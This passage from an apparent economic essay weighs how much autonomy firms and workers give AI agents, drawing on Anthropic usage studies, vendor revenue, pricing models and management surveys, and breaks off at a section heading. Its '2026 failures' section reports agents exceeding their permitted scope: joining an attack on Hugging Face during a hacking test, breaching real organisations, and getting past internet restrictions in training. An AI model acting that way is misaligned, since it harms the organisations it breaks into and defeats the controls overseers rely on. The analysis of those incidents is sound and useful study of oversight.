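Anthropic's employees are a useful test of the two readings because they know the models well, so they are unlikely to withhold autonomy out of unfamiliarity. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 the agents its employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

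Even so, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that these agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Gwern calculates that a faster model could make such sessions at most a quarter faster, while removing the waiting could make them five times as fast. This is probably the best evidence that human attention is limiting agents.

It doesn't show that the waiting is expensive. An idle agent costs very little, and the employee may be at lunch or busy with another agent. The firm usually wants to save the employee's time, not the agent's. If an employee returns after an hour and needs two minutes to answer a question, the agent has been idle for an hour, but the firm has paid for only two minutes of labour.

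Wilmers and colleagues found a more serious limit: even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building ways to monitor the agents, and the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

Both readings are probably right about different users. New users approve every action partly because that is the default and they haven't learned what the agent does well. Some of their caution will disappear with practice. But people who know agents well still interrupt them, answer their questions and spend time on better supervision, so some of the gap reflects real limits.

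How much autonomy users choose to grant also matters for policy. Anthropic advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that advice, but its records show experienced users moving away from such approvals. A rule that allowed only tool AI would forbid a way of working that many of them prefer, while a ban on unsupervised agents would still allow it if someone reviewed the result.

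### Chat and business use

Anthropic's Economic Index has tracked automation for longer than the company's studies of Claude Code have. The table shows the shares for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from the index's January 2026 edition. Automation includes "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth.

| Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
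|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |

Augmentation was ahead again three months after the August figures, which had made it look as if people were quickly giving up working alongside AI. Anthropic thinks new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively, but it still sees a slower trend towards automation.

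The mix of people who use chat may also have changed. If those who want to hand over whole tasks move to Claude Code, chat will look more collaborative even if people delegate more overall. The chat figures are therefore a poor guide to total demand for autonomy, and they became less useful as agents spread.

Business use through the API has consistently been mostly automation. A company's software usually sends the request and receives the answer, with no conversation in between. Office and administrative work, such as handling email and documents, rose by 3 percentage points to 13% of this traffic between August and November 2025.

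As with automated drafting in chat, staff may still approve the results before using them, so this doesn't show that firms want the AI to work unsupervised.

### The same work in different products

The latest edition of Anthropic's index, from June, rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work). About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more to Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of output, and the rest came from people wanting different kinds of output.

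Blog posts are the clearest example of users granting different amounts of autonomy for similar requests. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

Better models don't explain the whole gap either. Claude Code uses Anthropic's more powerful Opus models much more often than chat does, but among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher than chat. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Part of the remaining gap may come from self-selection, because someone who wants to discuss every paragraph is likely to open a chat window. The logs don't show how much of the gap comes from this preference rather than the product's design.

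The one-prompt blog posts also have no quality score. The user may have received a good article or a draft that took an hour to rewrite. A user who spent 13 rounds on a post may have ended up with something worth publishing, or may simply have enjoyed the process.

### More human turns on better-paid work

The June index also finds that people take a more active part in better-paid work. Anthropic matched work conversations in chat and Cowork to the occupations that normally do such tasks. Conversations in the highest-paid third had 1.53 times as many turns as those in the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each one.

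Anthropic says this looks more like AI helping people than replacing them. If the most valuable work also needs the most human direction, tools and supervised agents should capture a large part of its value. This would fit Autor and Manyika's argument that expert work benefits most from collaboration.

But the numbers can also be read as evidence of more delegation. Multiplying them gives about twice as much output per conversation, so people gave roughly a quarter fewer prompts for each page Claude wrote. They were more involved in total because the jobs were bigger, but they delegated more in each turn. The types of output that used the most computing were also those in which Claude had the most autonomy.

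The comparison leaves out Claude Code, where people delegate most. Occupational wages are also a crude measure of a task's value, since a manager's trivial memo and a plan to save a failing factory can fall into the same group.

### Agents that companies build themselves

Many firms build their own agents on top of a vendor's model, and vendors see only part of what these agents do. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners who build these agents, analysed the 86 systems that were in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026).

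They found that 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable, and named reliability as their biggest challenge. They often gave agents to their own employees before customers, because mistakes did less harm there and someone was available to catch them. Even agents for outside customers typically helped experts, who checked the final output.

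The interviews also bear on Gwern's claim that firms will move towards autonomy because humans are slow. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work in the background, including one that prepared insurance approvals for clinicians, and some handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. Only five, including voice agents, had to respond in real time. In the survey, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

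So a short wait for human approval would not slow most of these agents much. The reviewer's wages could still matter, especially as the number of jobs grows, since 72% of practitioners said they had deployed agents partly to reduce the hours people spend on tasks. Removing the reviewer would save more of those hours, but these firms mostly hadn't done so.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating their percentages as estimates for all companies. Their data end in November 2025, before the much better models of 2026 were released. A ten-step limit that made sense when agents often lost track of their tasks may be unnecessary for newer ones. The finding shows that firms could get value from closely supervised agents, but not that firms will keep supervising them so closely.

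### More tools that act

*How are AI agents used?*, a broader source by Merlin Stein, examined 177,436 publicly available software tools for AI agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein tracked the share of action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use over those 16 months. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. This is a clear sign of demand for more than tool-only AI, since people who only wanted advice would have little reason to install software that clicks and types.

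It is much weaker evidence of demand for unsupervised agents, because the owner of an agent with a payment tool can still require approval for every transfer.

Stein measured use by counting downloads, so he doesn't know how often agents called the tools. A developer may download a tool and try it only once, while a bank may use a private tool thousands of times a day without appearing in the data. The figures are better evidence of what developers are trying than of how much work agents do.

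### Why software may mislead

Nearly all these records come largely from software development. It accounts for almost half of the tool calls through Anthropic's API, and for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads in Stein's collection. Codex and Claude Code both began as coding products.

Programmers have unusually good reasons to let an agent work on its own, because they can test its code and usually undo a bad change. A lawyer whose agent negotiates a contract can't make the other side forget an offer. Anthropic says that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take much more effort.

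When checking an agent's work is expensive, a firm might drop the reviewer or avoid agents altogether. We therefore can't use a high rate of automatic approval among programmers to predict how much autonomy a hospital or an insurer would choose.

The vendors' records also leave out some of the most autonomous work. Anthropic's figures on turns, approvals and interruptions come from interactive Claude Code sessions, where someone is present to interrupt. Its June study of coding excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also exclude non-interactive runs, such as those started by a batch script, when they measure how long Codex works each day.

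These exclusions make sense in studies of how people work with agents, but they bias the evidence on unsupervised agents. A company that schedules an agent to update prices every night and never reads the results would be missing from the figures on approvals and interruptions. If such use is growing faster than interactive use, people could be granting agents much more autonomy overall even while every interactive session remains well supervised.

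## What companies pay for

Vendors charge for an agent's work whether or not anyone reviews it, so sales figures include the unsupervised work that studies of interactive sessions leave out. But vendors rarely report sales by how closely people supervise a product, and several now sell an assistant and an agent in one package.

### Products sold as assistants and as agents

Microsoft 365 Copilot started as an assistant that drafts, summarises and analyses inside programs such as Word and Excel. Companies buy it by the seat, a licence for one employee. Windows Latest's *Microsoft says MS 365 Copilot is now a daily habit* (2026) reports 15 million paid seats in January 2026, and Tech Times' *Microsoft Copilot Adoption Surges as Enterprise AI Usage Reaches New Highs* (2026) reports 20 million in April. Microsoft doesn't publish its revenue from Copilot. At the launch list price of $30 per user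 a month, 20 million seats would bring in $7.2 billion a year, though a customer like Accenture, with more than 740,000 seats, presumably pays less per seat.

GitHub Copilot, which at first only suggested code as a programmer typed, had 4.7 million paid subscribers in January 2026. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024, mostly from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025).

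Among products sold as agents, Claude Code has grown fastest. The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) reports a run rate of over $200 million for Claude Code in July 2025 and $500 million for the code editor Cursor in June. *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut*, by Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary, reports that Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion by February 2026. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, also sells an agent product called Agentforce. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current contracts, passed $500 million in October 2025 (Salesforce, 2025) and $800 million three months later (Salesforce, 2026).

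| Product | Sold at first as | Date | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mostly ChatGPT subscriptions | Assistant | 2024 | $3.7 billion, booked revenue |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Assistant | April 2026 | Over 20 million paid seats |
| GitHub Copilot | Assistant | January 2026 | 4.7 million paid subscribers |
| Cursor | Assistant, later an agent | June 2025 | $500 million, run rate |
| Claude Code | Agent | February 2026 | $2.5 billion, run rate |
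| Agentforce | Agent | January 2026 | $800 million, recurring revenue |

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot may well have earned more than Claude Code and Agentforce combined. Agents were growing much faster, but from a small base. Agentforce's $800 million was about 2% of Salesforce's yearly revenue, and in October 2025 only 9,500 of its 18,500 deals were paid.

The comparison gets less useful after that, because the assistants became agents. Tech Times reports that in April 2026 Microsoft was making Agent Mode the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Agent Mode carries out several steps inside a document. By October, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*, Copilot combined Chat, Cowork, Autopilot and Code. A company that renews its seats may want the agent, or it may want only the old assistant, which now comes with the agent.

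### How much of the growth comes from agents

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a much larger figure because a run rate projects recent sales over a full year. The formula, which Willison (2026) quotes from Reuters Breakingviews, multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12. The resulting run rate is more than double the revenue Anthropic booked in the twelve months to September.

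By a rough estimate, Claude Code accounted for about a sixth of this growth up to early 2026. Anthropic's total run rate was about $3 billion at the end of May 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 the company booked about $4.7 billion, or $19 billion a year. Over roughly the same period, Claude Code grew from almost nothing to $2.5 billion a year.

The true share for agents is higher, because other companies' agents also run on Anthropic's models. But adding those companies' sales to Anthropic's would count some of the money twice, since Cursor, for example, pays Anthropic for some of the computing behind its product. We can't work out the share from how customers pay, either. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) divides the 2025 revenue into about $3.8 billion from usage charges and $789 million from subscriptions, but customers can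 get Claude Code either way, and usage charges also cover software that sends Claude a single request and stops.

Most of Anthropic's growth came after February 2026, and the Claude Code figures can't explain it. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. Growth slowed in the third quarter, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) discusses whether demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation. Price cuts could also explain the slowdown, since lower prices can hold back revenue even as use grows.

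OpenAI's revenue growth is even harder to divide between chat and agents. Its 2024 revenue came before the current Codex agent existed, so agents can explain very little of it. Since 2025, paid ChatGPT plans have included Codex, so a subscriber who uses both pays a single fee. Codex's large share of tokens doesn't reveal its share of revenue, because a flat subscription costs the same however many tokens the customer uses.

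Agents account for billions of dollars of new revenue, and probably much of Anthropic's growth. Nobody outside the two companies can say whether agents account for most of it. Even a full breakdown would mix supervised agents with unsupervised ones.

### Seats, tokens and results

Charging by the seat works for an assistant, which needs a person to use it, but an agent that replaces staff reduces the number of seats a vendor can sell. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2026 that every per-user business at Microsoft "will become a per-user and usage business" (The Decoder, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is "more about getting intense users"*, 2026). GitHub Copilot had already switched. Six months later, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers paying for usage had grown by more than 75% in a quarter, and that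 use of credits for GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled.

Microsoft evidently expects a growing share of its revenue to come from work that no longer depends on how many employees are using a computer. Usage charges connect spending to the value that agents deliver less directly than Nadella says, because a customer who pays by the token also pays for failed attempts. If an attempt costs $2 and the agent succeeds half the time, each success costs $4 on average. A vendor who improves the agent so that it succeeds on the first try will collect less for the same job.

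Payment per result moves that risk to the vendor, who earns nothing from a failed attempt. Both sides must be able to recognise the result at a reasonable cost, which is one reason this pricing suits customer service better than, say, legal strategy. The vendor must also be confident enough in the agent to let its own revenue depend on it. Of the three ways to charge, payment per result comes closest to a price for autonomy, because the customer pays for work completed without any employee's involvement.

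Salesforce sells both seats and Flex Credits, which pay for certain AI services. MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that use of these credits grew by almost 150% in the quarter to October 2026. The company also counts "agentic work units", its term for tasks completed by an agent. Salesforce (2026) reports 7.2 billion of them for that quarter, but the count now includes newly acquired products and does not show what a unit was worth.

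### A resolved case and a human-handled case

One of those acquired products is Fin, a customer-service agent developed by the software company Intercom. It answers customers without an employee approving its replies. Reuters' *Salesforce trotz Rekordquartal mit enttäuschendem Ausblick* (2026) puts the purchase price at $3.6 billion. Intercom launched Fin in 2023 at a published price of $0.99 per resolved case.

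If a shop gets 1,000 customer queries and an employee who costs $30 an hour needs 12 minutes for each, handling them all by hand costs $6,000, or $6 per query. If Fin resolves 600 and passes the rest to employees, the shop pays $594 for Fin and $2,400 for labour. The total is $2,994, about half as much.

A strict tool that drafts replies could also reduce labour costs. Productivity gains in the earlier trials of assistants reached about 50%, which would cut the labour cost per case to $4. The next table excludes the price of the tool.

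| Cases Fin resolves | Fin, then unaided employees | Fin, then employees with the tool | Tool alone | Tool's share of the best saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $3,996 | $2,796 | $4,000 | 62% |
| 60% | $2,994 | $2,194 | $4,000 | 53% |
| 80% | $1,992 | $1,592 | $4,000 | 45% |

In this example, the tool captures about half of the gain, and the cheapest arrangement uses both products. The example probably overstates the agent's savings, because the agent resolves the easy cases. If an employee would have spent 8 minutes on each of those cases instead of 12, the agent saves about $3 per case, not $5.

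Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Some of the customers who leave have given up. If they make up a tenth of the 600 resolved cases, the shop has saved $3,006 and disappointed 60 customers. The saving disappears if each of them costs the shop more than about $50 in lost business. To estimate that loss, the shop would have to track repeat contacts and later purchases, because the invoice shows only how many cases were counted as resolved.

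The amount billed is also less than the benefit when the agent works well. Fin charges 99 cents for a case that would have cost the shop $6, so the shop saves about $5 for every dollar it pays.

### Why firms set token budgets

Agents use far more computing than chat because they keep rereading their own work. A chatbot might read a 2,000-token question once and answer it. An agent that takes 50 steps, adding 2,000 tokens to its record at each step and rereading the whole record each time, reads about 2.5 million tokens. Vendors charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but the bill still grows quickly. Anthropic says in its filing that its agentic products use more computing than its other products.

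These bills surprised some large customers. Uber used up its annual budget for agents by March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Corporate America Is Starting to Ration AI as Cost Skyrockets* (reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*). Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI* reports that Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each of certain coding tools, and that Walmart capped the use of its in-house agent. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) adds Meta and AT&T to the list. Every manager at Cisco now has a token budget and can switch off an agent that isn't worth its cost, according to Inc. Russia. In November, Apple was limiting its engineers to $200 a day, according to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*.

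Uber's limit for one tool is fifty times the $30 list price of a Copilot seat, and Apple's comes to about $4,000 a month. A firm that allows this much presumably thinks the first thousand dollars of agent work is well spent, so the limits show only that some of the spending above them was not worth the cost.

Some of this spending was certainly waste. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026) describes research by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries. Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days while an internal ranking listed the heaviest users, and some reportedly left agents running for hours just to use more tokens. At $221 million a month, Meta would spend about $2.7 billion a year, slightly more than Claude Code's run rate in February. Amazon also dropped a ranking because employees were running pointless tasks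 to climb it.

Typical companies spend much less. SemiAnalysis found monthly caps of $250 or $500 per employee at some firms and around $2,000 at others, such as Stripe. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the heaviest-spending businesses pay about $7,500 per employee a month, but the median is far lower.

Budgets also affect which product people choose. SemiAnalysis found that some employees now do their early drafting in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which doesn't count against their token budget, and use Claude or Codex for harder tasks. This modestly supports the case for tools, because these employees find an assistant good enough for part of their work when agent time is scarce. But they are also saving their budget, and might use the agent for everything if it were free to them, as OpenAI's own staff mostly do.

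### Klarna's return to human staff

Both sides of the argument often cite Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. It froze most hiring outside engineering in 2023. Early in 2024 it launched a customer-service chatbot, built with OpenAI, and claimed the chatbot could do the work of 700 full-time employees.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted to Bloomberg that trying to cut costs had reduced the quality of service. According to Mezha's summary of the interview, *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, Klarna had begun recruiting people again to work remotely and log in when needed, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person.

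The pilot had only two people in it, though headlines treated the change as the failure of AI customer service. Klarna kept its AI and still expected to shrink from about 3,000 employees to 2,500 within a year, but it gave up the idea that no customer would need a person. In terms of the review rule, Klarna had underestimated the harm a bad answer could do, so it added people for the customers who wanted them. It didn't have staff approve every reply, as a tool-only rule would require.

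Siemiatkowski has since become bolder again about cutting jobs. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that in February 2026 he expected fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, down from about 7,000 in 2022 and 3,000 at the time. He expects to get there through attrition of about 20% a year. If Klarna replaced nobody who left, it would fall below 2,000 in about two years, so even this forecast allows for a fair amount of hiring. The drop to 2,500 hadn't happened either, based on these rounded figures.

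He told Reuters the same month that more and more of Klarna's remaining jobs would be about relationships with merchants and consumers, according to CNA's *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth hikes costs* (2026). Klarna's newest product also keeps a person involved. Its November 2026 announcement, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, describes a shopping assistant that makes bookings and handles returns but drafts email replies for the customer to approve.

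Klarna's finances don't show how much its service agent was worth. The company lost $26 million in the last quarter of 2025, but analysts attributed the loss to processing and funding costs. Layoffs, the hiring freeze and AI in other departments all contributed to the fall in headcount, so the reduction of 4,000 jobs can't all be attributed to the chatbot.

### Narrow systems that already work alone

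The AI products that earn the most without a person approving each decision are much older than Claude Code. When someone opens Instagram, software predicts which ads the person might respond to, runs an auction among advertisers and displays the winning ad, all in a fraction of a second. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported about $160 billion of advertising revenue in 2024, about 35 times Anthropic's revenue for 2025.

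Showing ads chosen for each viewer would lose money if a person had to approve every choice. If an employee earning $30 an hour took five seconds to approve one ad for one viewer, the approval would cost about 4 cents. At $10 per thousand views, the view would bring in 1 cent.

The ranking software is worth less than the full $160 billion, because advertisers paid for space long before software could choose the viewer, and some of their spending only moves customers from one brand to another. But the extra revenue from showing each viewer a suitable advertisement depends almost entirely on letting the software choose it.

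Robotaxis are a newer and much smaller example. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025. Its remote staff can respond to a car's requests for help, but they don't approve each turn. A driver in every car would remove the main saving. The rides show that customers will pay for autonomous driving, but Alphabet doesn't report Waymo's profit and the division that contains it loses billions of dollars a year, so it's unclear whether the service is profitable.

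Both the advertising software and the car are narrow systems. Aguirre's proposal would allow them, but a strict tool-only rule would forbid them, starting the economic loss with revenue that companies already earn. "Narrow" and "human-directed" are therefore separate restrictions with very different economic costs.

These systems, like Yudkowsky's examples of software that acts alone, are a weak guide to general agents. A badly chosen advertisement wastes about a cent, and Waymo could spend years measuring how often its cars made dangerous errors, but a general office agent keeps getting tasks that nobody has tested it on.

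### Why spending is a poor measure of value

Revenue from agents and tools is hard to compare because prices change for reasons unrelated to usefulness. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026. It also reports that Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, even though freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic.

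Some writers go further and argue that investors are subsidising the price of tokens. Landymore and Digiday both suggest that today's prices may be the lowest customers will ever see. The argument fitted Anthropic in the first half of 2025, when its computing and infrastructure cost twice its revenue. A year later these costs had fallen to 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 before returning to a loss in the third. Customers as a group now pay more than the computing costs, but some who run agents all day on a flat subscription may still cost Anthropic more than they pay, and would use agents less at full price.

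Some of this spending is on experiments. Anthropic's customers spent about nine times as much in September 2026 as the same customers had a year earlier. Some had found work that agents do well, but others, like Meta and Uber, encouraged staff to try everything, then cut back after seeing the bill. Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and the company warns in its prospectus that they may change how much they spend, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). If a few firms change their policies, the effect on revenue could therefore be mistaken for a change in the value of agents.

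Charging by the token also biases the comparison, because tokens are a poor measure of value. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says customers are using more agents for more steps, which raises the number of tokens per task and therefore Anthropic's revenue. A firm that switches from a $30 seat to $1,500 of agent work spends fifty times as much, but the value it gets may rise by far more than that or hardly at all.

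## Surveys of managers and workers, and the effect of the 2026 failures

Sales figures don't show how many buyers leave an agent's work unreviewed, so consultancies and software vendors have asked managers. In surveys published in 2026, the share of firms that let AI act without a person's approval ranges from 7% to 59%, largely because the surveys asked different questions.

### How the wording changes the answer

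Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, surveyed 1,333 senior leaders at firms with annual revenue of at least $500 million. TCS (2026) reports that 10% allow AI agents to carry out decisions without human approval "across multiple functions or business areas". A bank that let one agent refund small charges without review, but had staff approve everything else, would not count toward the 10%. The headline of the company's announcement omits the condition about multiple functions, so readers could easily mistake 10% for the share of firms with any unsupervised agent.

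In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, the figure was four times as high: 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions (EY, 2026). These included starting financial transactions (21%) and signing and executing contracts (19%). But EY surveyed only organisations that already use agents. If half of all comparable organisations used them, the 41% would be about 20% of all of them. A person can also review an agent's decision afterwards, so some of the 41% may have only supervised agents.

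The highest figures come from a survey of 3,600 managers by the research firm Vanson Bourne for Avanade, an IT consultancy founded by Accenture and Microsoft. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that, for each of five kinds of AI, 54 to 59% of managers said it could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. Two of the five are predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which repeats fixed office steps such as copying figures between programs. Firms were running both unattended long before ChatGPT, so the answers about them are weak evidence of demand for new agents.

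The figure for generative AI is 54%, and The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* gives part of the breakdown. Across all countries, 19% of managers said generative AI completes defined processes from start to finish without routine approval, and 29% said it needs explicit approval before it acts. Subtracting the 19% from the 54% leaves about 35% whose generative AI works within set rules without routine review. The 19% is probably the best estimate here of the share of large firms that have an unsupervised generative AI agent, though someone may still check unusual cases.

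HFS Research (2026) surveyed 505 executives at some of the world's largest companies and found that only 7% operate AI with high autonomy in critical workflows.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFS Research | 505 executives | High autonomy in critical workflows | 7% |
| TCS | 1,333 leaders | Agents decide without approval across multiple functions | 10% |
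| Avanade | 3,600 managers | Generative AI completes processes without routine approval | 19% |
| EY | 1,754 leaders whose organisations use agents | Agents make or approve material decisions | 41% |
| Avanade | The same 3,600 managers | As in the 19% row, or generative AI acts within rules without routine review | 54% |

All five figures could be accurate. Suppose the manufacturer in the invoice example lets an agent pay small bills by itself and has people approve everything else. The company would count towards both Avanade figures, and towards EY's if its managers considered the payments material. It would not count towards the TCS figure, because only one department uses the agent, or towards the HFS figure, because small bills are not critical.

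### Who answers, and who pays for the survey

Executives may also overstate how advanced their firms are, in surveys as well as in public. ap Verlag's *Deutsche Unternehmen überschätzen ihre KI-Reife* reports that 75% of managers in the Avanade survey agreed that their company presents itself as more mature in its use of AI than it is. Firms can also be less cautious than their official policies suggest. In the same survey, 45% believed their staff use AI output without checking it.

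TCS, EY and Avanade all sell help with adopting AI, but this interest doesn't clearly bias their estimates in one direction. They could use a low figure to sell help with using agents more widely, or a high one to sell help with controlling them.

The sponsors' interest matters more when they link good controls to good results. EY compared organisations that could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents with those that could not. It found that 64% of the first group counted time or cost savings among the agents' most valuable outcomes, compared with 39% of the others. The first group is only 6% of the sample, about 105 organisations. EY acknowledges that this is a correlation. Well-run firms may be better at both controls and savings.

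### What counts as a failure

In EY's survey, 99% of organisations had an agent issue or near miss in the past year that required someone to step in or repair something. That includes wrong actions that somebody blocked in time, and the survey didn't measure severity. A clerk stopping an agent from paying the wrong supplier would count, even though the review worked as intended. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards organisation, found that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the last year.

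Among the organisations EY surveyed that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 62% of those with weaker controls and 77% of those with stronger controls stopped every such action before it took effect. Somewhat more than a third of the combined group had at least one mistake that took effect. We can't tell from this whether removing reviewers is worthwhile, because we don't know how many mistakes there were or what they cost.

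EY's results also suggest that firms would like to use more autonomy than they do. About a third of organisations trust agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval, but only 21% have agents that initiate such transactions. This fits Anthropic's idea that people use less autonomy than models can handle. But firms' trust in agents doesn't prove that the agents are ready, and 55% of leaders named agents' reliability or judgement among their top three barriers to deployment.

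### More agents, but no wider effect on profit

In its August 2026 survey, the consultancy McKinsey asked how widely firms use agents, which is separate from how closely people supervise them. NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* reports that about 40% of organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share rose only one point, to 22%.

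Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings, a share McKinsey describes as flat. The share could have stayed flat as the use of agents grew because agents aren't very profitable, but it could also be that the firms that expanded their agents were already among the 37%, since larger gains at those firms wouldn't raise the share. The 37% also covers AI of every kind, so it can't be used to compare agents with tools.

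ITPro's *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* reports a survey by the research firm Gartner that used a stricter measure and found that just 3% of organisations had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains. A firm that hoped to save $10 million and saved $4 million would count towards McKinsey's 37% but not Gartner's 3%.

Firms also struggle to use the time that AI frees. Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies, surveyed 2,005 executives, and 79% had agents in production. Mills (2026), in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*, reports that 46% found it difficult to use the freed time, the most common obstacle to measurable value. In the economic models, autonomy added very little when people stayed in their old tasks. If managers don't know how to use the hours an assistant saves, an unsupervised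 agent that saves more will be worth less to them than its speed suggests.

### What workers want

The programming site Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and technology professionals in June 2026 and found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. However, 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention, according to *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026).

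The 63% figure does not necessarily conflict with the records in which experienced Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in over 40% of sessions. "Intervention" could mean a single correction halfway through, so many of the 63% may already be using supervised agents.

Workers outside technology also seem to want some review. In January 2026 Connext Global, a business services company, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at work. According to SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight*, 17% said AI can run with minimal human involvement. Another 35% thought it was reliable with light review, and 35% thought it needed dedicated human oversight. The difference between the last two groups matters economically because light review preserves most of the time saved.

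People can doubt that agents are ready and still want to use them. TechIntelPro reports that in an EY survey of American employees, 84% were eager to use agentic AI in their jobs, while 56% worried about their job security when working alongside it.

Anthropic's survey of workers is the most informative, because it linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they use the product. When asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, over half described working with AI on something meaningful, keeping a career that matters or finding new kinds of jobs. Just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their work. The two groups must overlap, since each includes more than half of the respondents. People evidently see collaboration and automation as compatible, and may want a tool for one part of their job and an agent for another.

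Respondents who handed more whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and four other aspects of work. They were more likely than others to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, and about as likely to say they were learning more. Anthropic can't rule out that people who like AI simply delegate more, but it found much the same pattern after accounting for how long people had used Claude.

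Workers with at least 15 years of experience thought AI could do a smaller share of their tasks by itself than first-year workers did, by roughly 10 percentage points. Experienced workers may know more about what can go wrong, or they may be protecting their own position. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and knowledge of the situation.

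The sample probably overstates how much workers in general want to delegate. About 30% of respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions. Women, who handed over whole tasks less often than men in similar occupations, made up only 12% of respondents. None of these surveys offered workers a choice between the same agent with and without review, with a stated difference in time or pay.

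### The failures of 2026

AI agents acted outside their permitted scope several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

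These failures happened in the developers' own tests and training, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent that processes invoices would exceed its permissions. They are better evidence of how bad an error could be. An agent that stays within the systems the firm has opened to it might at worst pay a bill twice, but one that goes outside them could do more damage. That possibility raises the expected cost of a missed error and makes it more valuable to keep a reviewer.

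### Did firms become more cautious?

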